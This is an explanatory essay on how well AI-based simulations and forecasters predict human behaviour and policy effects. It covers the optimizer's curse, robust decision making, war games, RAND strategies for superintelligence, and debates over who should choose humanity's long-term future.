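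The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), even though averages should be easier to predict than individuals. Averaging the answers of eight to ten real people would be about as accurate.

A model trained on survey results may do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that can run on a laptop. The researchers tested it on unseen questions from survey families in its training data. About 4.5 per cent of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real results, compared with 5.6 per cent for the very simple method of using the national result for every group. On entirely new questions, the model did worse than Claude Opus 5.5, which had no special training for the task.

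### Predicting what a policy would change

A government usually knows roughly what people think and wants to know what would happen if it did something different. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the effects measured in 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4 played people who had seen a particular message and people who had not, and the difference between their answers gave the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results.

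GPT-4 was much worse at judging the size of effects. In a commentary on the study, which has since appeared in *Nature*, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. The agents in Park's revised paper exaggerated more, even with interviews and surveys. Their median effect across five experiments was 4.9 times the real size, though they ranked the five effects well.

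Suppose a vaccination campaign is worth its cost only if it raises uptake by at least three percentage points, but it would raise uptake by only two. A simulation that doubles every effect would predict four, so a government relying on it would pay for a campaign that isn't worth the cost. The same simulation could still pick the better of two campaigns. Bickley suggests using language models for that purpose, alongside small pilot studies, and notes that model and human forecasts together were more accurate than either alone.

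The combined effects of several factors are even harder to predict. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions are common in economic policy. For example, a rise in interest rates hurts people with large mortgages and helps people with savings, so its overall effect depends on how many there are of each.

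Most builders of simulated people check whether the answers look right, because real experimental results are scarce. This can be a poor guide to whether the simulation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. Suppose real people's support for a policy averages 50 without a message and 52 with it. A simulation that gives 51 both times is only one point out each time, but it misses the effect completely. One that gives 40 and 42 is ten points out each time but gets the effect exactly right.

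Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment testing 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate change. The models' answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points out of 100, nearly as accurate as ordinary statistical regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, how realistic the answers were had almost no correlation with how accurate the estimated effects were (0.10).

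When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the errors in estimated effects grew in eight of nine cases. One model's error in predicting what people would do rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. The simulations also greatly overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulations, depending on the prompt.

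The models in this test were small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. The regressions also had the advantage of learning from real responses. Even so, how lifelike a simulator seems is a poor measure of its accuracy, since a better model could have the same gap between realism and accuracy without anyone noticing.

### When people react to each other

In all of these tests, people answered questions individually. In a bank run or an election, people respond to what others do, and small errors in predicting individuals can add up or amplify one another.

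A few researchers have started to test simulated groups. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat three experiments on foreign policy. In one, people chose how to respond to an epidemic after reading the options described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The original participants had decided alone, as a group of equals in an online chatroom, or as a leader with advisers, and GPT-4o played all these roles. In the two group settings, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons.

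Coin flips would do at least that well about 11 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. The experiments also barely tested the simulation of groups, because discussion had hardly changed the effects among real people. A simulator could therefore predict the group results just by modelling individuals accurately. A case where discussion reversed people's decisions would be a much better test.

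Larger simulations exist, but their size is not evidence of accuracy. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* mentions OASIS, a platform that ran a million language-model agents on imitations of Reddit and X to study how information spreads and groups polarise. Testing such a simulation would mean comparing its predictions with what a real network did afterwards. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed simulations of this kind in 2025 and found that many researchers had instead relied on whether the behaviour looked believable. That standard is too low for a simulator that governments might use to choose policies.

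### AI against expert forecasters

AI forecasters have a better record than simulations of society, and they mostly don't use such simulations. A language model reads the news, looks up how often similar events have happened, and estimates the probability of an outcome. The outcome is usually known within months.

The usual measure is again the Brier score, averaged over all the questions, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 90 per cent chance scores 0.09 if nine of them happen, while one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, because easy questions give everyone a low score.

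Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents research a question separately, and a supervising agent looks into their disagreements. A formula then moves the answer away from 50 per cent, because language models tend to hedge. The team tested it on two sets of questions:

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Comparison |
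|---|---|---|
| 498 from ForecastBench, a public test | 0.1076 | 0.1110 (superforecasters) |
| 1,610 from prediction markets | 0.1258 | 0.1106 (market prices) |

The system matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, on the first set, with a difference too small to be meaningful. On the second set, it was less accurate than the markets, but combining its forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. The second set covered politics, economics and technology, and all its markets settled within the same seven weeks of 2025. It contained only 322 events, each at five dates, so it is smaller than its total number of entries suggests.

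An AI tested on past events may find the answers in its search results. For example, a search for analysis of a company's share price may return an article published after the date in question. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 per cent of their search results revealed later information. They also tested the system on live markets, where it did about as well as market prices in a small sample.

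By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems could forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds a seasonal cup with about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran. Astral Codex Ten reports that people took the first two places in the spring cup and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, the same AI was about fortieth, which shows how much luck can affect rankings based on fifty questions. Preseen's AI also beat every human in a separate finance tournament. The post concludes that AI may be very slightly ahead in finance and people very slightly ahead elsewhere.

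The trend favours AI, and developers have released stronger models since then. But computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think most of the remaining error is due to chance. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next year or two should settle this.

In the same post, two AI forecasters estimated the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040 at 7 and 8.8 per cent. A human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody can score these long-range forecasts before 2040.

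The post also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with verification of data centres. The two systems gave it chances of 1 and 2.2 per cent. Plan A's forecasters give their plan 3 to 15 per cent. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, admits he rejected the AIs' answer because the question was so unlike those they had forecast well. He also notes that AI specialists have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He may be right, but a government could give the same reason for rejecting any long-range forecast it disliked, and a good record of forecasting elections would not refute that reason.

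### How far ahead the tests looked

| Method | What researchers checked | Time from prediction to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World3 | World totals, such as population and food | Up to about 50 years, mostly before the main runs separate |
| Models of life outcomes | Grades, eviction and job loss in single families | About six years |
| Simulated individuals | Survey answers, games and responses to messages | Almost none, since people answer on the spot |
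| Simulated small groups | Decisions after one discussion | Almost none |
| AI forecasters | Elections, conflicts, prices and other news events | Mostly weeks to a year |

A simulator that compared futures for a civilisation would have to predict how whole societies respond, over decades, to policies that nobody has tried. No method in the table has passed a test that combines even two of these difficulties. World3's projections span decades, but it has not been shown to distinguish one policy's results from another's. Language models can often predict which of two messages will work better, but only for people who respond individually and within minutes. AI forecasters predict events in real societies, but they are scored only on what happens under the policies that governments adopted.

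The six-year predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge also slightly overstate how well models would forecast a civilisation's future. The teams could learn from thousands of similar children whose results at 15 they already knew, but there are no similar civilisations that have already reached 2060 to learn from.

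## The limits of long-range simulation, and planning without prediction

Long-range simulation has four problems that faster computers don't remove by themselves. A supporter could reply that the simulators behind these poor results were too small, and that a superintelligence would have enough computing power to model every household on Earth. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) reasonably doubt that this would help. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, written for RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, they compare adding detail to a model to make it more certain with "a dog chasing its tail".

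### Small errors grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that rounded one number from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one.

Suppose a simulation of society starts with an error of 1 per cent, and the error doubles every year. After n years the error is 2ⁿ per cent, so it passes 100 per cent in about seven years. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately adds only about 3.3 years, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. To keep the error below 100 per cent for 50 years, the initial error would have to be about one part in 10¹⁵. The world's yearly output is more than $100 trillion, and measuring it that accurately would mean knowing it to within about ten cents. A faster computer can't provide this accuracy, because it doesn't measure the starting conditions.

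The usual reply is that averages can be predictable even when details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 5 December 2076, but July of that year will almost certainly be warmer there than January, because the seasons depend on sunlight, not on today's weather. Some facts about societies are predictable in the same way. Demographers can estimate fairly well how many people will be 60 in 2076, because all of them are already alive.

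Errors can also shrink. In the simple model of unemployment described earlier, any error in the starting figure falls by 21 per cent a month, so only 6 per cent of it is left after a year.

This reply works as long as the same forces keep pulling a society back towards the same average. It helps much less with an event that changes the average itself, as the arrival of superintelligence presumably would. If a treaty might either hold and bring slow growth or collapse and bring war, the average of the two describes a future that will not happen. Which one happens may depend on details such as who is president that year, and the simulation loses those details first.

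### People respond to predictions

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can affect the outcome it predicts. For example, people who read that their bank will fail on Friday take their money out on Thursday.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to a forecast. Suppose that when the forecast is that x per cent of drivers will take the motorway, 80 − x/2 per cent of them do. If the forecast were 80 per cent, only 40 per cent would take the motorway, but a forecast of about 53 per cent would come true. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that there is a forecast that will come true as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in behaviour. But the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, and more than one forecast may come true. If depositors believe whatever they read, a bank will fail if the published forecast is that it will fail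 and survive if the forecast is that it will survive, so the forecaster's choice determines the outcome.

New policies cause similar trouble. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can break down once a government acts on them. If wages lagged behind prices in the past, a model fitted to those years will predict that a burst of inflation makes workers cheaper and creates jobs. But once workers expect the inflation, they ask for higher pay in advance, and the jobs don't appear. Many economists respond to this argument, known as the Lucas critique, by modelling people's aims and constraints, which should change less than their habits when a policy changes. Language-model agents might eventually do this well, though so far they have tended to exaggerate people's responses.

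Simulating a future that contains superintelligence is harder still, because the simulator has to work out what minds at least as capable as itself would do. If it could do this exactly, and faster than they could, it would already be the more capable mind. It would also need an enormous amount of computing. If each simulated future lasts 30 years and contains one mind that needs as much computing as the simulator, running 1,000 futures would take 30,000 years, unless they ran in parallel on more computers. Simpler models of these minds would need less computing, but nobody could check whether they behaved like the minds they represented.

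One reply is that a weak chess player facing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can easily predict who will win. Someone who knew what a superintelligence wanted could likewise predict that it would probably succeed, without knowing how. This is convincing for a world with one superintelligence whose aims people know. If several superintelligences have different aims, predicting the outcome is more like predicting a match between two grandmasters. If people don't know the aims, they can't tell which outcome would count as winning.

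### There is no earlier transition to test against

Nobody can validate a simulation of the transition to superintelligence, because no society has yet gone through one. The closest comparisons are probably the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and historians have few figures for the first. Even with three comparable cases, a simulator that is right only three times in four would get all of them right 42 per cent of the time.

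Modellers can test the parts of a simulation separately, such as its estimates of how quickly companies adopt a new tool or how often arms agreements last ten years. They can also predict what each new generation of AI will do and score the prediction within months. Someone could train a language model only on texts written before 1800 and ask it about the next century.

These tests are worth doing, mainly because a simulator that failed them should not be trusted with anything larger. Passing them would be weaker evidence. If a simulation has ten parts, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working in new conditions, the chance that all ten work is only 35 per cent. The most important stage, in which AI designs better AI than people can, is also the least like anything the modellers could have tested.

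### The winning policy is usually a lucky one

More computing power lets a government compare more policies, but comparing more policies also tends to inflate the top policy's score. Suppose 1,000 policies all deserve a score of 50, but the simulator's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top policy will score about 82 on average, roughly 32 points more than it deserves.

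Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. The errors may average zero for every policy, and the winner will still tend to disappoint, because a policy is more likely to come top when its error happens to be in its favour. Companies that test many changes to a website have the same problem with the changes they choose to launch. With equally good policies and the same errors, the curse grows with the number of policies as follows:

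| Policies compared | How much the winner's score exaggerates its value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 points |
| 30 | About 20 points |
| 1,000 | About 32 points |
| 1,000,000 | About 49 points |

Choosing the winner from equally good policies does no harm unless a government gives up something better to get it. If officials know that the present policy is worth 60, they would be trading it for one worth 50 that they believe is worth 82.

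The curse is weaker when some policies really are much better than others, because a very good policy can rank first without luck. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to their own paper, in which they replaced some figures because of a simulation error and found the same pattern.

Their remedy is to treat each score as uncertain evidence and combine it with what people expected beforehand, using Bayes' rule. In the simplest case the formula is:

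corrected value = m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average value people would expect such policies to have before seeing any scores, τ is how widely they expect the true values to vary, and σ is the typical size of the simulator's errors. If m is 50 and both τ and σ are 10, a score of 82 shrinks to 66. If the policies are all equally good, τ is 0 and every score correctly shrinks to 50.

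The correction can change the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar policy scores 65 with a typical error of 5, and an untried one scores 80 with a typical error of 20. With m at 50 and τ at 10, their corrected values are 62 and 56, so the familiar policy ranks higher. In a discussion of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong essay, one reader made the same point with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had an accurate label of 50. The other nine had unreliable labels, the highest of which was 60, and each held 45 coins.

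Another reader of the essay was unhappy that it did not say which prior expectations to use. Statisticians can partly solve this by estimating those expectations from the scores. If repeated runs show that the typical error is 10, and the scores of 1,000 policies also have a standard deviation of 10, then noise explains all the variation and the policies hardly differ. This approach is a form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used such an analysis, as did a similar paper published a year after theirs.

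Averaging 100 runs of each policy would cut a random error of 10 points to 1, but neither extra runs nor the correction can remove the effect of a false rule in the simulator. If everyone in the simulation obeys the law, strict policies will look better than they are, and the correction will treat this advantage as real.

### Testing plans instead of predicting

Lempert and colleagues think that models have a better use than predicting what will happen. They are concerned with deep uncertainty, which means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. Their answer is a kind of exploratory modelling that they call robust decision making. In a later account, Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says that its purpose is to use computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. It works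 roughly as follows:

1. The people involved list the actions they could take, the things they can't control, the ways these might affect each other, and the standards by which they would judge the results.
2. A computer combines different assumptions into a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions, and runs every plan in each.
3. It calculates each plan's regret, which is how much worse the plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future.
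4. The people choose a candidate that has low regret in most futures and by most of their standards.
5. The computer searches for futures in which the candidate fails.
6. The people repair the plan, often by adding a rule for changing course, and the computer tries to break it again.
7. When they run out of time or ideas, they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another plan was better.

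Here is a small example with invented values. The regrets are in brackets.

| Plan | Value if alignment is easy | Value if alignment is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at full speed | 100 (0) | 0 (70) | 70 |
| Raise a ceiling slowly | 80 (20) | 60 (10) | 20 |
| Halt | 50 (50) | 70 (0) | 50 |

The slowly rising ceiling has by far the smallest largest regret, although it is not the best plan in either future. It also has the highest average value whenever the chance that alignment is easy is between 25 and 75 per cent. Two people who put that chance at 30 and 70 per cent could therefore agree on the plan while still disagreeing about alignment. However, someone who is 90 per cent sure that alignment is easy would do better, on average, by building at full speed.

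Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on the question of how governments could keep economies growing in the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. They used a deliberately simple model called Wonderland. At first, the only policy in the model was to speed up the fall in pollution per unit of output. A small speed-up did badly in futures where the economy grew much faster than pollution per unit of output fell. A crash programme did well in those futures but was needlessly expensive in others. None of the 16 fixed plans they tried was robust.

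They then let governments set a pollution target and adjust their policies each year to meet it. This worked better, but the computer found a future in which cleaner growth in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the target wrecked their economies. The next version, Safety Valve, relaxed the target if meeting it cost more than 1 per cent of national income. It had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

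The computer had picked the futures to cover a wide range of assumptions, not according to how likely they were, so this does not mean that Safety Valve had a 2 per cent chance of failing. Lempert and colleagues so found the plan that did best in the 51 bad futures and compared it with Safety Valve. That plan had looser pollution targets, but governments had to meet them at any cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Safety Valve has an average regret of 0.1 in the other futures and 4 in the bad ones, while the alternative has 0.3 and 1. If p is the chance of a bad future, the alternative is better when 3p is greater than 0.2 × (1 − p), which means p is above about 6 per cent. Officials then only have to decide whether p is above or below that figure, without agreeing on its exact value.

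This search offers some protection against the optimizer's curse because it looks for conditions in which the top-ranked plan would fail, whereas an ordinary ranking favours plans that look good by luck. But it can vary only the assumptions already in the model. Lempert and colleagues asked a panel of RAND experts to imagine surprises, then added these to the model. They also admit that no accepted standard exists for judging whether a set of futures is good enough. This is a serious weakness in planning for superintelligence, since a plan could succeed in a million simulated futures that all share the same mistake.

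The method also relies on being able to change course. A government can easily relax a pollution target, but it might not get another chance to change its policy after handing its nuclear missiles to an AI.

### Scenarios and war games

A written scenario doesn't need a computer model, so it can include things that nobody knows how to put into equations, such as a president's vanity. Its writers also have to work out who does what and when, which often exposes a missing step. The AI Futures Project based *AI 2040* partly on conversations with experts at the leading AI companies and on tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis.

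Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to come true. If a story has 20 steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a 12 per cent chance. Writers can avoid this problem by not claiming their scenario is likely, but they don't always. The AI Futures Project says that in *AI 2027* it "predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

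A few scenarios are also a poor test of a plan. Lempert and colleagues reproduced three scenarios from the Global Scenarios Group, in which the world continues much as it is, slides into barbarism, or adopts different values. The small speed-up in pollution control did well in all three, by every standard they used. But the same plan failed catastrophically under slightly different assumptions about the slide into barbarism.

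War games add opponents. The nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him, but another player may well think of them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of games at RAND called Day After AGI. In each game, the players face a crisis that threatens American security or the economy and marks a step towards a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the national security adviser then leads them through what the crisis means.

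Sytsma (2026), a later report in the same series, draws on 26 games about economic disruption. Players considered what governments would need if public trust, the economy and technical control of AI were all at risk of collapse. Such games are a good way to find out that two departments each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the legal power to do what everyone recommends.

These games can't show how likely anything is. If the players started a war in 20 of 26 games, the chance of a real war would not be 77 per cent, because the organisers chose the crisis and the players knew that nobody would die. The 26 games also wouldn't count as 26 independent tests, since Sytsma's report covers only two scenarios. In any game about superintelligence, a person has to decide what the superintelligence does, so the players may learn a good deal about how officials behave under pressure but little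 about an opponent cleverer than everyone in the room.

### Finding questions with earlier answers

Nobody can score a forecast about human extinction by 2100 in time for it to be useful as feedback. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for nearer events that ought to change people's minds. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three people with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change this estimate considerably. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to score. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much they would change their minds if it did or did not happen.

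A good question has a reasonable chance of changing someone's estimate by a large amount. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent. They would raise that estimate to 30 per cent if a certain event happened, which has a 20 per cent chance, and lower it to 5 per cent otherwise. The average change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 percentage points. A second event would lead them to raise the estimate to 60 per cent, but it has only a 1 per cent chance of happening. Its average change is about 1 point, so it is less useful to watch for, although it would be much more alarming.

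Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One interview question was whether AI systems in any country will do serious harm to people's rights, for instance by keeping at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. An adaptive plan needs signals to change course, and a government could use such an event as one.

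The scores depend on what people say would change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues can't begin to check whether it really does until 2030. An event might also change everyone's mind and still have little to do with extinction. The most informative question was about AI causing large numbers of deaths while governments responded ineffectively. Even that question scored only 6.34 per cent of the maximum possible, and the event would give warning only after many people had died.

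### Keeping options open

RAND gave the US government similar advice about superintelligence in 2026. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises RAND's strategy, Freedom of Action, as spending money now to be able to choose later. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in what the government chooses.

The strategy has four parts. The government would invest in AI safety and in sharing the benefits of AI. It would learn to monitor advanced AI and computing power at home and abroad, and develop ways to verify agreements. It would overhaul its security agencies and help citizens and companies prepare for a crisis.

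These preparations are meant to keep seven larger strategies available. One of them, Co-Development, is a joint project in which a US-led consortium that includes China pools compute and builds safe superintelligence under shared governance. The United States could instead dominate AI and suppress its rivals, rely on informal cooperation and good preparation, or seek a worldwide moratorium. It could stop its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes. It could leave safety to markets and competition. If everything else failed, it could build hardened settlements where some people might survive.

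Which of these makes sense depends on five questions that nobody can yet answer:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for going faster is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI live together stably? | Building it is more attractive | Restrain it, or protect civilisation in other ways |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperation is possible | Only coercion could hold AI back |
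| Could one country gain a decisive strategic advantage? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can technology controls stop a rival's programme? | Deterrence is possible | Some countries can carry on while others stop |

By this reasoning, a government that committed to a joint project today would be betting that countries can cooperate and that people can live with what they build. RAND would have the government develop verification methods first and decide whether to commit once it knew more.

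Waiting is risky because an option may disappear in the meantime. Suppose one of two strategies is right, and each is equally likely to be. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one 20, so choosing now is worth 60 on average. Keeping both open for a few years reduces the final value by 10 but raises the chance of picking the right one from 50 to 80 per cent, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10, or 74. If one strategy is certain to disappear during the wait, the government still loses the 10, and the remaining strategy is equally likely to be right or wrong, so waiting is worth only 50. With these invented numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of losing an option is below about 58 per cent.

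A treaty may be the option most likely to disappear, since it becomes harder to negotiate as one side pulls ahead and as more chips end up in places unknown to inspectors. The preparations can also interfere with each other. A rival that sees the United States preparing its security agencies to exploit AI may well conclude that the United States has already chosen to race.

Two related RAND studies put less weight on choosing between grand strategies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however fast it comes, without trying to win a race or slow one down. RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* includes several "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking whichever strategy a government later adopts. Better ways to verify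 what other countries are doing with their chips come close to this standard. A joint project and a moratorium would both need them, and a government that planned to stop its rivals by force would need them to avoid attacking the wrong data centre.

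## Who chooses the future, and the standing of simulated people

A government that keeps its options open still has to choose between them in the end, and even a perfect simulator could not make that choice for it. Take two invented futures. In the first, people are rich, but a security service reads their messages and closes down parties it dislikes. In the second, people are poorer and much freer. The simulator predicts both exactly, and officials score each from 0 to 100 for income and for freedom:

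| Future | Income | Freedom | Total with 60% weight on income | Total with 40% weight on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 90 | 30 | 66 | 54 |
| Freer | 50 | 65 | 56 | 59 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on income falls below about 47 per cent. Two officials could agree about every event in both futures and still disagree about which is better, so more computing would not settle their disagreement.

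The officials also have to judge how to combine the scores. With equal weights, the richer future wins by 60 to 57.5 if they add the scores. If they multiply them, the freer future wins by 3,250 to 2,700, because multiplying penalises a future heavily for doing badly at anything. Forethought suggests that the value of the long-run future may be closer to a product of how well civilisation handles several separate challenges.

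Officials could ask the simulated residents which future they prefer. But people who grew up under the security service may well approve of it, and people in the freer future may be horrified by it, so someone would have to decide whose opinion counts.

### Governments and voters

Elected governments are the obvious candidates to set the weights. Voters have to live with the result, and they can remove a government that chooses badly. Dario Amodei has said that AI needs "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Lovely, 2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*).

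But most elections measure people's wishes badly. If a richer future gets 40 per cent of the vote and two similar free ones get 35 and 25 per cent, the richer one wins, even if 60 per cent of voters would prefer either of the others. Approval voting, in which people tick every option they find acceptable, could avoid this. Forethought complains that hardly any major institution has adopted the better methods, because a new voting rule changes who has power. It suggests that people setting up new institutions could use realistic simulations to compare voting rules before choosing one.

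A better voting rule would still leave out foreigners, children and people not yet born. This omission matters little for a lending rule that the next government can repeal, but it is serious for a choice that would bind people for thousands of years.

### A long reflection

William MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher, would postpone such choices. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes three stages. Humanity first makes itself safe from extinction, then takes its time to work out what it wants, and only then makes changes that it can't undo. Ord calls the second stage the long reflection. In interviews quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of that time as seven hours is of an 80-year life.

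MacAskill's reason is that thoughtful people have been confidently wrong before. Aristotle spent much of his life on ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably make mistakes just as serious, and permanent weights would preserve them. During the reflection, AI could supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but MacAskill wanted people to make the judgements, at least at first. Telling obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". If people never agreed, they could compromise by devoting one part of civilisation to art and ordinary flourishing and another to pure bliss.

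The economist Robin Hanson thinks the idea is terrible. He argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that small changes in how people live add up within a few decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing them for centuries would take a world government. People would also get used to a static world of debate and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could make it last forever.

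Ord wants only "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", and would hold back only major steps such as redesigning human biology. This answers part of Hanson's objection, since governments can ban one kind of project without freezing everything else. But people's religions, families and loyalties would keep changing during the debate, whether or not anyone decided they should. The objection is much more serious for a 10,000-year reflection than for a 20-year one.

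By contrast, Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before careful and modest people are in charge of the future. He thinks that if such people do take charge, most of the terrible outcomes will already have been avoided. A plan to reflect later therefore doesn't remove the need to reduce the risk of those events now.

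The proposed reflection has also become much shorter. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) reports that people in the field now take seriously the idea that AI could complete the reflection in weeks or months. Torges thinks that AI can greatly speed up the discovery of facts, but that people change their values through experience and practice, which take as long as they always have.

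### What an idealised humanity would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes an objective for a friendly AI, which would predict the result of such changes without waiting for people to go through them. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. It would then repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the wishes that converge.

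With this approach, programmers would not have to write down a complete list of human values, which they would almost certainly get wrong, and the first people to build a superintelligence could not simply impose their own. It would also settle disagreements that come from factual mistakes. For example, if many people support the security service only because they wrongly think it prevents terrorism, their informed wish is to abolish it.

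Disagreements about values are harder, because there is more than one way to idealise a person. One version of the procedure might give a man 40 more years of study, and another 40 years in a monastery. If the scholar he becomes in the first gives income a weight of 60 per cent and the monk he becomes in the second gives it 30 per cent, they choose different futures, and the AI needs another rule to choose between them. Torges argues that no procedure has a special claim to be the right one. A reader discussing *The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts that people will naturally arrive at the best ethics as they become cleverer and better informed.

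Torges adds that even a single clear answer would not change what anyone values. If an AI told you that after enough reflection you would want to fill the universe with a particular crystal, you still wouldn't want to. That is true, but people act on predictions about their future values. A smoker who hears that nearly all former smokers are glad they stopped has a reason to stop too. If every reasonable way of idealising people led them to reject the security service, that would be good evidence against it, though no one knows how often the different ways would agree.

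*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that people should go beyond using AI for prediction and hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values in response to moral arguments, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. This would avoid making today's values permanent. But developers would have to teach the AIs what counts as a good moral argument, and that choice could determine which values the AIs ended up with.

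### Steering without consent

The philosopher Émile Torres objects that AI companies are already choosing the future for everyone. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres argues that the companies never asked the public whether to build a technology that their own leaders say might kill everyone. Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, but no election followed. Torres calls the result tyranny and wants the companies shut down.

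Torres cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 10 per cent were more excited. Torres concludes that the public would probably vote to end the enterprise. Pew did not ask that, and people can worry about AI and still want the medicines it might produce. Torres also blames the companies' attitude on a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The complaint about consent holds either way, because even a company with admirable motives would need permission.

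A stricter view is that nobody should steer civilisation as a whole, with or without a vote. Karl Popper favoured "piecemeal engineering", in which people solve the most urgent problems one at a time without a design for the whole of society. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) accepts much of this case, since earlier generations' utopias often look dreadful to their descendants. But it argues that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and that people would face choices, such as whether to speed up for the sake of cures or slow down for the sake of safety, that they can't make without some idea of where they want to go.

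Shutting down the companies would also steer civilisation, and some people would object. If every person on Earth had a veto, it would block both building superintelligence and banning it. Torres's charge is more persuasive as a demand that companies and governments ask people first and accept their answer.

### Lock-in and keeping options open

Consent matters most when people can't withdraw it later. This kind of lock-in has been rare because rulers die, officials change their minds and empires run out of money. AI could remove some of these limits. A government could have AI enforce a law indefinitely, and an AI police force would not have to retire and could stay loyal to the regime. Forethought also worries that the first country or company to seize resources in space would keep them permanently.

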